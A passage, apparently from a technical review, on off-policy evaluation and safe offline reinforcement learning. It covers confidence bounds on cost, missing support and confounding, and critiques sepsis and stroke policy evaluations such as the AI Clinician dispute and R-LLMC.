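Capping can only lower the mean, so the result is still a valid lower bound. A high cap makes the last term of the formula large, while a low cap discards too much of the return. The cap must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so it is chosen on a twentieth of the trajectories and the bound is computed on the rest.

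One test of the bound used 100,000 trajectories from a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was 316, though the largest possible was about $10^{9.4}$. The new method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154, while the simplest inequality gave −5,831,000. In a simulation built from a large company's advertising data, the method needed two million trajectories to show that a policy with 0.086 expected clicks per user was better than one with 0.0765. The company's website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few hospitals could collect as many records.

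A safety check needs an upper bound on the cost instead. If the cost $C$ is at most 1, the analyst can recode it as $1-C$, as was done earlier with clipped weights, and subtract the lower bound on $1-C$ from 1. Thomas and colleagues prove that missing support can only lower the expected weighted return, so the resulting upper bound stays valid. In effect, it treats every unsupported trajectory as having the maximum cost.

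This protection makes the bound loose. Suppose the clinic for frail patients has 10,000 single-visit logs, with 100 referrals and no falls. The table gives 95% upper confidence bounds on the protocol's fall rate, calculated using the doctors' known 1% referral rate. Empirical likelihood, the method in the last row, reaches 95% confidence only approximately.

| Method | Upper bound on cost | Needs support |
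|---|---|---|
| Simplest inequality, using the largest weight | 0.37 | Yes |
| Capped bound on $1-C$ | 0.105 | No |
| Bound using the sample variance and the largest weight | 0.026 | Yes |
| Binomial limit after keeping logs in proportion to weight | 0.009 | Yes |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.006 | Yes |

With a limit of 0.05, the protocol passes under three methods and fails under two, so the clinic should choose the method before seeing the results. The capped bound on $1-C$ is high because the weights of harmless trajectories vary, which adds uncertainty even when nobody falls. The other methods use the weighted costs, which are all zero here.

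With no falls among 100 referred patients, the risk of a fall after a referral is at most about 3%. The protocol refers 30% of patients, and multiplying the two gives the figure of 0.009.

### Empirical likelihood

Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, construct a different confidence interval for single decisions. They consider every distribution of weights and outcomes that has a mean weight of 1 and under which the observed data are not too improbable. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value among these distributions.

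The method assumes that the behaviour policy could take every action the evaluation policy might take, and that the largest possible importance weight is known. The distributions it considers may give some probability to one combination missing from the data, such as the largest weight with the worst outcome, so the upper bound on harm is above zero even if the logs contain no harm.

They computed 2,400 intervals on 40 classification datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. Their intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. Intervals based on the normal distribution were about as wide but contained the true value only 91.2% of the time. A binomial method like the one in the table did so 99.6% of the time, but its intervals were typically 2.9 times as wide.

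However, the 95% guarantee holds only in large samples, and a record with no harmful cases does not count as large for this purpose. For the 52 surviving trajectories, none of which contains a violation, the method's usual cut-off gives an upper bound of 3.6%, while the exact bound is 5.6%. If the true rate were 3.6%, 52 trajectories would contain no violation 15% of the time. Good average coverage on rewards therefore does not justify relying on this bound when the logs show no harm.

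### Resampling and worst-case reweighting

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that exact bounds can need more data than a field such as robotics can supply. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new datasets from the logs with replacement, repeats the estimate on each and takes a high percentile of the estimates as the upper bound. This bound is approximate but usually needs less data.

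Lee and colleagues avoid repeating the whole estimation. Their COptiDICE algorithm already has a state-distribution ratio $\omega$ for the policy, so it looks for the reweighting of the logged transitions that makes the estimated cost as high as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\omega(s,a)\,C(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\varepsilon .$$

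Here $\hat p$ is the distribution of the logged transitions, $\tilde p$ is the reweighted one and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reweighted data must also satisfy the flow equation. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound equals the ordinary estimate, and a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a higher bound.

Suppose 2% of the logged transitions have a cost of 1, every ratio is 1, and the flow equation imposes no further restriction. With $\varepsilon=0.004$, the bound is about 3.4%. A related method, CoinDICE, sets $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of logged samples, which gives a valid confidence bound in large samples. In COptiDICE, the user chooses $\varepsilon$, so the bound has no fixed confidence level. The bound also depends on the ratios being correct, and the semi-gradient shortcut described earlier makes them incorrect.

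The bootstrap and the worst-case reweighting both use only the costs in the logs. If every logged transition has zero cost, every resample and every reweighting gives an estimate of zero, so the upper bound is also zero. Both methods are therefore least useful when harm is rare or support is missing, unless the analyst adds the missing outcomes by hand.

### Pessimistic cost models

An analyst can train several versions of a cost model, on different samples or with different starting values, and use the highest prediction. This *ensemble* does not formally require support, but it assumes that the models will disagree about unfamiliar actions, which is not certain, and that at least one will predict a high enough cost.

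Many reinforcement-learning programs train two reward models and use the lower prediction to avoid overestimating reward. Using the lower prediction for cost could underestimate it, so *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) leaves this step out of its cost model. The method treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A separate model of the logged actions detects them, and training pushes their predicted cost towards 1.5 times the limit. The policy then gets credit only for actions whose predicted cost is within the limit.

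Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the cost model and can also raise its predictions for familiar actions near the edge of the data. The model can help choose a cautious policy, but its output is no longer an estimate of that policy's cost. A clinic that trains a policy this way still needs to test it separately against the limit.

Another approach is to rely on the new policy being close to the old one. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove that

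$$V_C(\pi_e)\le V_C(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_A)\sqrt{2\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step and $\kappa$ limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, in both directions and in every state. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the largest average increase in cost, in any state, from taking one action under the behaviour policy before following the evaluation policy.

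The bound is very loose. Suppose the policies choose between two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45), the discount factor is 0.9, each step costs at most 1, and $\epsilon_A$ is zero. The second term is then 10, which is already the largest possible discounted cost. The bound also doesn't cover an action mask that removes an action the doctors sometimes took, because the divergence of the logged policy from the masked one is infinite. The masked policy may be much safer than the doctors' practice, but the bound can't show this.

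### When the logs never contain the fallback

When nobody took the fallback, an analyst can still use *partial identification*, which means reporting every value that is compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. Suppose the doctors for frail patients never refer anyone, the protocol refers 30% of them, and a patient whose dose stays the same has a 2% risk of falling. If $c$ is the unknown risk after a referral, the protocol's cost per visit is

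$$0.7\times0.02+0.3\,c=0.014+0.3\,c .$$

Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall risk is between 0.014 and 0.314. The interval is 0.3 wide because the logs contain nothing about 30% of the decisions, and collecting more records under the old policy wouldn't narrow it. Using a confidence interval for the 2% risk would widen it slightly.

The gap grows over several visits. If a referral could affect everything that happens afterwards, the share of patients who fall at least once in five visits could be anywhere from 4% to 85%. The low figure assumes that a referral prevents all later falls, and the high figure assumes that every referral leads to a fall.

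The clinic can still use the interval to make a decision. With a limit of 0.05 falls per visit, the protocol complies if the risk after a referral is at most $(0.05-0.014)/0.3=0.12$. The clinic can then ask a specialist whether more than 12% of waiting patients could plausibly fall, which is an easier question than whether the protocol as a whole is safe.

A *smoothness assumption* can narrow the interval by limiting how quickly risk changes between similar actions or patients. Suppose the fallback is a dose of 2 mg, the doctors never prescribed less than 4 mg, and the risk of a fall changes by at most 0.01 per milligram. The risk at 2 mg is therefore within 0.02 of the risk at 4 mg, and the width of the interval shrinks from 0.3 to 0.012. Suppose instead that the doctors referred only patients aged 80 or over and the protocol refers patients aged 75. A limit of 0.01 per year of age then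 gives an interval of width 0.03.

These assumptions need a meaningful measure of similarity. Milligrams and years provide one, but there is no obvious distance between a referral and an unchanged dose. The logs can show that an assumed limit on how fast risk changes is too low, if risk changes faster between logged doses, but they can't confirm that the limit holds beyond those doses.

Some assumptions that look like smoothness do not narrow the interval. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assume that the expected violation changes by at most a constant $K$ times the total variation distance between two state distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For costs between 0 and 1, the assumption always holds with $K=1$. If two distributions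 are 0.3 apart, their expected costs can then differ by up to 0.3, which gives the same width as before. Only a smaller $K$ would narrow the interval, and its value would have to come from outside the logs.

### Do learned policies meet the limit in simulation?

Researchers can use simulators to check whether a policy learned from logs keeps within its limit. Kim and colleagues compared several methods on DSRL, a benchmark of logged data from simulated robots and vehicles, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.0. CORSDICE is their 2025 successor to COptiDICE. The table gives average costs from running the learned policies, each trained five times.

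| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Tasks below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all logs | 2.36 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 6 of 38 |
| Imitating safe logs only | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 30 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 12 of 38 |
| CORSDICE | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 38 of 38 |

COptiDICE exceeded the limit on most tasks even though it constrains an upper bound on cost. The bound had worked well on the small random problems, but on these tasks the algorithm has to learn its ratios with neural networks. CORSDICE met the limit on every task. Imitating the safe logs gave a slightly lower average cost than CORSDICE on Safety-Gymnasium, but it earned less reward (0.35 against 0.40) and exceeded the limit on four of the 21 tasks.

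An individual trained policy can exceed the limit even when the average is below 1.0. CORSDICE is designed to use as much of the permitted cost as possible, and its averages on three of the 38 tasks were 0.98 or 0.99, so some of its policies may well have exceeded the limit. The costs were also measured by running the policies, which the clinic cannot do before deployment. The results compare learning methods, but they don't measure how accurately anyone could have predicted these costs from the logs.

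### Learning from logs without violations

Most of these methods learn what is dangerous from logged violations, but there may be none where people work carefully. Xue and colleagues describe robot operators who step in whenever a collision is near. The logs then contain no collisions, but they include some states from which a collision is unavoidable without the operator. A learner that treats every logged state as safe may steer the robot into those states. A hospital would have the same problem if nurses always caught patients before they fell and the new policy had to work without the nurses.

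Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Policies trained simply to imitate the remaining data exceeded the cost limit on every task. FISOR, a method designed to avoid all violations, also exceeded it on every task. It had met a strict limit on all 26 tasks in a comparison by Kim and colleagues, but those logs included violations.

Xue and colleagues propose a method called PROCO, which adds the missing knowledge in three steps:

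1. A language model reads a plain description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
2. An ensemble of models, trained on the logs, simulates short continuations from logged states. PROCO keeps the continuations that the cost function marks as unsafe.
3. A value model learns from these simulated violations which states lead to unavoidable harm. To be cautious, it uses the worst prediction in the ensemble.

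The table shows the averages over the 17 tasks for three existing learners, without and with PROCO added. Costs are again scaled so that the limit is 1.0.

| Learner | Cost | Tasks within the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The improvement in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. The policies also still commit violations. The stated aim is a cost of zero, but FISOR with PROCO averaged about six units per episode, where a scaled cost of 1.0 corresponds to 10 units.

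PROCO also used some real violations. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the generated cost function, which had to identify all of them. Policies were much less safe when they removed both this check and the one on how many safe samples the function marks as unsafe. Policies were also safer when the language model was o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro than when it was DeepSeek R1.

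Their strongest theoretical result assumes that the ensemble's predictions always include the true environment, which they accept is rarely true. Longer simulations reduced safety on the navigation tasks, where the environment was harder to model.

Like a specialist's judgement about the unlogged referral, the generated cost function adds an assumption about harm that the records can't confirm. A clinic could use PROCO to find a more cautious protocol, but the simulated violations would not be evidence that the protocol causes fewer than 0.05 falls per patient.

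## Evaluations on hospital records: sepsis and stroke

Researchers can measure an estimate's error in a simulator by running the new policy, but they cannot do this with hospital records. Readers can only judge whether the estimate is plausible and whether the same method gives sensible answers for policies that any doctor would recognise as good or bad.

Many published evaluations concern sepsis and use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The usual set-up divides each stay into four-hour intervals. In each interval the doctor chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes 25 possible actions. The main reward comes at the end of the record and depends on whether the patient survived.

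### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined this set-up with the records of 19,275 patients. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. They repeated this for 50 random splits. The learned policy was deterministic, so a patient had a weight of zero unless the doctors' treatment had matched the policy in every interval. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight.

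Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. The matching patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals for the learned policy and six for the most-common-action policy, compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays are easier to match because they involve fewer decisions. If a policy agreed with the doctors half the time, it would match every decision in one in eight three-interval stays, but in only one in 8,192 stays of 13 intervals.

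The difference in length of stay also affects the estimated value. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per interval. With 21% mortality and stays of 13 intervals, the doctors' treatment has a value of about $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)=30$. With the same mortality and stays of 3.7 intervals, the value would be 48. Correct weights would compensate by counting the long matching stays more heavily, but a group of 25 patients may contain very few of them.

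Gottesman and colleagues call 25 and 167 effective sample sizes, but these are counts of patients with a non-zero weight. Kish's formula, which also accounts for unequal weights, never gives a higher number and usually gives a much lower one. Suppose 24 of the 25 patients had two decisions each and one had six, and the doctors chose the evaluation policy's action with probability one half at each decision. The 24 patients would each have a weight of 4, the other patient would have a weight of 64, and Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 5.7.

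Without self-normalising, the per-decision and doubly robust estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A fitted model of the patients' responses valued the learned policy at about 70. With no deaths and stays of the usual length, the value would be 51, so 70 would require no deaths and shorter stays of about seven intervals. The self-normalised doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, but this advantage disappeared with the self-normalised per-decision estimator, which uses no model. Gottesman and colleagues point out that the model's overestimate carries over into the doubly robust estimate.

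### Why never treating anyone came out best

The self-normalised per-decision estimate was highest for a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who received neither treatment match that policy, and doctors withhold both mainly from patients who are not very ill, so the estimate reflects the survival of low-risk patients. Importance weights cannot correct this when no severely ill patient went untreated, as with the unstable patients under a mask, and the self-normalised estimate does not show that severely ill patients are missing.

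The same gap in the records can affect learning as well as evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients nearly always receive aggressive treatment, and many die. The algorithm had no untreated cases to learn from, so it selected an option with unknown results over one with known bad results. The evaluation method could then score these policies highly, because it also lacked the untreated patients whose outcomes would have revealed the mistake.

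In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) declined to report an off-policy estimate for their sepsis policy because, they argue, such an estimate would give a misleadingly high score to a policy that withheld treatment from critical patients. The patients who died would get almost no weight in the estimate. The researchers relied on medical judgement and a physiological model instead, and did not claim that their policy would improve outcomes.

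### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Its developers used 750 states and 25 actions and estimated its value with self-normalised weights. Jeter and colleagues criticised the work in 2019, and the developers replied that year. According to the reply, the critics found that a policy of giving no drugs also beat the doctors in most of their repeated evaluations, and argued that the bias behind this result could also explain the AI Clinician's advantage. They also questioned how well the model of patients' responses fitted the data and whether the records used for external validation were good enough.

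Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agree that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. They argue that this does not apply to their policy, because it recommends higher average vasopressor doses than the doctors gave. They add that when the two policies disagree, little can be inferred about either, regardless of which was right.

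The point about doses rules out the simplest form of the artefact, in which only untreated patients count, but not a milder form, in which the matching patients had short stays or needed only a few easily matched doses. The point about disagreement is correct, but it means the claimed advantage depends entirely on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. The number of those patients and the severity of their illness would be better evidence than average doses. Komorowski, Celi and a third developer, Aldo Faisal, also co-wrote the audit that found 25 matching patients.

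As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had. This shows only weak support. An action that doctors chose 5% of the time has a ratio of 20, and five such actions in one stay multiply to a weight of 3.2 million.

The developers also simulated 2.5 million stays with their model of patients' responses and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match does not show how accurate the model is for treatments that the doctors seldom gave. In response to criticism of the data, the developers say that they had excluded every hospital whose records were in doubt, and that the critics' replication attempt used a different model and included only patients who had received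 both drugs. They describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing, and accept that its confidence interval may be biased.

### Language-model policies and the one-patient estimate

Later work uses more flexible policies but still has too few matching patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) built R-LLMC, a policy in which a language model proposes treatments. The model learns to imitate the doctors and can output only codes for the 25 actions, so the probability of each action is known exactly. At each decision, R-LLMC draws eight proposals and a separate value model picks one, favouring those on which its own predictions agree.

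The probability of each final choice also has an exact formula. If $F(a)$ is the total probability of all proposals that rank no higher than action $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the same total without $a$, the policy takes $a$ with probability $F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$, so the numerators of the importance ratios have no error. The variance is still very large. If the language model copied the doctors perfectly and spread its proposals evenly over seven actions, roughly the spread that Pei and colleagues report, picking the best of eight would give a second moment of 3.9 per decision and about 800,000 over a stay of ten decisions, which is close to the average length in their data.

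The test set had 500 patients. In the table, outcomes range from −1 to 1, and the effective sample sizes use Kish's formula.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Largest patient's share of the weight | Ratios clipped | Doubly robust value | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (fitted model) | 500 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 98.8% | 0.8% | −1.50 | 0.40 |
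| Neural SARSA-Q | 1.0 | over 99.9% | 17.6% | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Language model, no fine-tuning | 2.1 | 63% | 88.9% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| R-LLMC | 1.9 | 67% | 47.1% | 0.88 | 0.69 |

For random treatment and for SARSA-Q, a value-based policy modelled on the AI Clinician, nearly all the weight falls on one patient. R-LLMC does little better, with two thirds of the weight on one patient. Its estimated advantage over the doctors is nevertheless 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The interval comes from resampling the 500 patients while holding the fitted models fixed, so it does not include uncertainty in those models. It also cannot show how the estimate would change if other patients carried most of the weight. Since 85% of the patients survived, an estimate that depends on one or two of them will often be close to 1.

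Clipping makes the estimates harder to interpret. Pei and colleagues clip each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which still allows a weight of $10^{13}$ after ten decisions. Removing the clipping changed R-LLMC's estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, but this agreement is weak evidence because both estimates depend on the same few patients.

The claimed gain is large when roughly converted into deaths. In the test set, 15.2% of patients died, after about ten decisions on average, which corresponds to a value of about 0.64 for the doctors. With stays of the same length, a value of 0.88 would mean a mortality of about 2%. Fitted Q-evaluation gives R-LLMC a value that corresponds to a mortality of about 13%. It also puts the doctors at 0.57 instead of 0.64, an error more than half as large as the gain of 0.12 it finds for R-LLMC. Pei and colleagues say that their values are not estimates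 of changes in mortality, and acknowledge the low effective sample sizes.

One of their controls suggests that the horizon causes much of the problem. A small neural network trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, even though clipping affected just 0.2% of its ratios. Small differences between two models of the same doctors, multiplied over a whole stay, concentrated the weight on a few patients. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the doctors' behaviour until the weights met a minimum standard. R-LLMC's estimated advantage there was 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

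Making a policy more cautious does not guarantee better overlap. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) evaluates a sepsis policy whose recommended doses were lowered as a precaution. One estimator gave degenerate results because the importance weights had almost no overlap, and the results plot omits it. The reference value for the other estimators comes from fitted Q-evaluation with complete rewards, so a good score means agreement with another model rather than with patients' outcomes.

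### When random treatment wins

If one patient can determine an estimate, a bad policy will sometimes look good. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on the sepsis data, varying the learning algorithm, the reward and the estimator. In some, random policies scored higher than the learned ones. The table shows part of one comparison. The reward subtracts an early-warning score for each interval and a further point for death, so values closer to zero are better. The patients' actual average return was −4.39.

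| Policy | Self-normalised estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitating the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The self-normalised estimator ranks random treatment above the doctors, an imitation of the doctors and a learner designed to be cautious. The doubly robust estimator ranks giving everyone the highest dose of both drugs second out of ten policies, while the self-normalised one ranks it ninth. Luo and colleagues note that the imitation policy's value should be close to the patients' actual outcomes. The self-normalised estimate of −4.22 is close, but the doubly robust estimate of −0.36 is so far off that all the doubly robust values are doubtful.

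Random treatment ranked worst in Pei and colleagues' doubly robust estimates, with a value below the lowest possible outcome, but here its estimated value was higher than the doctors'. One would expect both results if the estimate depends mostly on which patient happens to receive the largest weight.

### Confounding can mislead even with good overlap

*Confounding*, a separate source of error, occurs when something the analysis does not adjust for influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and the records do not show which half. The doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for the severely ill and from 10% to 8% for the rest. Mortality would be 24% if everyone were treated and 30% if no one were. In the records, though, 34% of the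 treated patients died and 18% of the untreated ones, so the evaluation would favour treating no one.

The weights would pass every check. The doctors appear to treat half of all patients at random, so in 10,000 records, evaluating the no-treatment policy gives 5,000 patients a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of zero. The mean weight is 1, the effective sample size is 5,000, and the standard error is about half a percentage point. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate of 18%.

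If the records included severity, untreated patients would have a weight of 5 for the severely ill and 1.25 for the others, and the estimate would be the correct 30%. The effective sample size would fall to 3,200. Adjusting for more of the doctors' reasons makes their decisions more predictable, so it can reduce confounding but worsen overlap.

Intensive-care records leave out some of the reasons for doctors' treatment decisions. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' data, doctors gave vasopressors in only about 40% of the states shortly before a patient's death, and much less often in the last ten hours. The learned policy recommended them far more often. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn that this difference does not show the doctors were wrong, because families often decide to stop extraordinary measures and the training data did not include those decisions. Without them, an analysis may make it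 look as if withholding vasopressors caused the deaths.

An analyst can also introduce confounding by simplifying a record that does contain the reasons for the doctors' treatment choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped measurements into 100 states, four repetitions with different random starting points agreed with the original run on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with that run was 14%. At most one of several conflicting groupings can adequately summarise what the doctors were responding to.

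Simpler evaluation methods do not avoid the problem. Some sepsis studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The policy appears to be right if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, but Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for policies that recommend random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive much larger doses than most of those recommended, so the plot mainly shows that patients on high doses die more often.

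### A stroke registry with only two decisions

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied both kinds of error in the records of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The six possible treatments combined drugs that prevent blood clots with cholesterol-lowering statins, and each patient had only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Even so, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$.

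Rhee attributes the low effective sample size mainly to anticoagulants without a statin, which the learned policy recommended much more often than the doctors did for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This treatment made up 2.5% of prescriptions. If the doctors chose an action with probability 2.5%, its ratio is at most 40, and the product of two such ratios is at most 1,600. For a weight to reach nearly $10^{15}$ over two decisions, the estimated probabilities of the doctors' actions must have averaged about one in 30 million, far too small to measure with 44,894 patients. Correct weights average 1, so the chance that any of these patients would have a weight that large is less than one in 20 billion. The model of the doctors' behaviour must therefore have been badly wrong for some patients.

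The learned policy chose the doctors' treatment for 62% of patients in the acute phase and 71% at discharge. If agreement at the two decisions were independent, nearly 20,000 patients would match at both. Counting matches, as in the 2018 sepsis audit, would therefore have been reassuring, even though the result from Kish's formula was not.

The policy also had an action mask based on clinical guidelines. The mask corrected the 6% of choices that broke a rule, and defaulted to a conservative treatment when it had ruled out all others. One rule prohibited giving patients with atrial fibrillation antiplatelet drugs alone, which moves probability towards anticoagulants. This rule may therefore have contributed to the poor overlap.

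Because of the weights, Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation. The reward was based on a seven-point disability scale, divided by six, so one point, the smallest difference patients would notice, is 0.167. The table shows the estimated improvement over the doctors for different versions of the reward.

| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
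| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Three-month disability minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| The same, with deterioration also adjusted for prognosis | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year disability minus predicted disability | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

The predictions come from a model that leaves out the treatments. It uses the patient's condition and history at admission, and the type of stroke, which doctors determine only at discharge. The model explained 70% of the variation in three-month disability. Rhee subtracted its predictions from the outcomes, leaving the part that these characteristics did not explain. The apparent benefit then shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

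In a correct evaluation, this subtraction would make no difference, because the same patients would arrive with the same prognosis under either policy and the prediction would cancel when their values are compared. The drop therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, although the state contained 421 features. Part of the drop may have other causes, because the learned policy changed with the reward and the standard reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. The prediction may also absorb up to 27% of a real treatment effect, by Rhee's estimate. Correcting for that would raise +0.0033 to about +0.0045, less than 3% of a noticeable difference. These records give no good evidence that the policy helps patients, though they do not rule out a small benefit.

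A conventional sensitivity check did not reveal the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The high E-value of 18 for the estimate of +0.0101 mostly reflects statistical precision, because Rhee calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error. Treating the 15 cross-validation results as independent would have raised it to 302. The E-value also does not cover prognosis that enters through the reward, as Rhee stresses.

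Comparing estimators did not help much either. A clipped doubly robust estimate differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the improvement in question. Removing prognosis from the reward reduced the gap to 0.007, within Rhee's tolerance of 0.02. That tolerance is nearly three times the original improvement, so two estimates could fall within it even if one indicated benefit and the other harm.

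### What to demand of a published estimate

Readers need to see the weights as well as the estimate to judge overlap. A paper should report the number of patients with a non-zero weight, Kish's effective sample size, the mean weight and the largest share of the total weight held by any one patient. It should calculate these before clipping, both for each decision and for the whole stay, and also report the proportion of ratios that clipping changed. The patients who hold most of the total weight should resemble the rest in severity and length of stay.

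The same code should also evaluate the doctors' own policy, whose value is known, and random treatment and no treatment, which should do worse. The estimate for the doctors' policy should match the recorded outcomes, and the uncertainty about any other policy is at least as large as the error in that estimate. If random treatment or no treatment beats the doctors, the method cannot be trusted to rank the learned policy either. Papers that rely on a value model should fit a separate one for the evaluation. In Rhee's experiments, the values that learning algorithms assigned to their own policies were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

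No calculation on the weights can rule out confounding. Researchers should list the reasons doctors have for choosing each treatment, say which of them the records contain, and ask clinicians who make these decisions to review the list. The state should include everything relevant that was known before the decision and nothing from after it. For example, Luo and colleagues removed a feature for the fluid given in the current four hours because it was part of the action. The estimated improvement should also hold when the analyst summarises the patient's history differently and when baseline prognosis is removed from the reward.

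Finally, a paper should express the possible effect of unrecorded factors in the units of the outcome. The stroke policy's original gain of 0.0069 corresponds to about 0.04 points on the seven-point disability scale. Unrecorded factors would be enough to produce this gain if they made the prognosis of patients who received the policy's preferred treatments about 0.04 points better than that of similar patients who did not.

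## Changing the policy or collecting new data when the logs cannot answer

A better estimator rarely helps when one or two patients account for most of the importance weight, or when nobody in the logs took the fallback action. The analyst can instead evaluate a policy closer to the logged decisions, but the estimate then describes that policy rather than the original one. The clinic can also collect new records, but this exposes new patients to decisions that nobody has fully tested, so it needs its own safety limit.

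### Three responses to missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues measure missing support by the share of the evaluation policy's decisions that fall on actions with zero logged probability. They call this share the *support divergence*:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)=0}\pi_e(a\mid s)\Big].$$

For single decisions, the expected weight equals $1-D$, so an analyst can estimate $D$ by subtracting the mean weight from 1. The divergence $D$ matters most in a search over many policies. Even with unlimited data, one badly supported candidate can cause a search that uses ordinary weighting to return a policy that falls short of the best candidate by the reward range times the largest $D$ among the candidates.

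The simplest response is to forbid every unsupported action and renormalise, as an action mask does. This brings $D$ to zero, but the policy can then never choose an action that is untried in the current case, even if it worked in many similar logged cases. The running system must also look up the old policy's probabilities at every decision, so after several rounds of updates it needs all the earlier policies to be available.

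The analyst can instead allow the unsupported actions and fill in their outcomes with either the worst possible reward or a model's prediction. The bias is then the average error of these values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Doubly robust estimates already use a model's prediction in this way.

Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to restrict the search to policies whose divergence is at most a chosen $\kappa$. They enforce this by keeping the mean weight close to 1, which requires only the logged probabilities of the actions taken. In practice, they add a constant to every reward so policies with more total weight score better.

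They tested these methods on image labels and credit-card records, setting any logging probability below 0.01 to zero. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly on both datasets and improved the least with extra data. Doubly robust estimation and the restricted search did well on both. When the researchers removed some input features from the reward model, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate. The restricted search was unaffected because it doesn't use a reward model.

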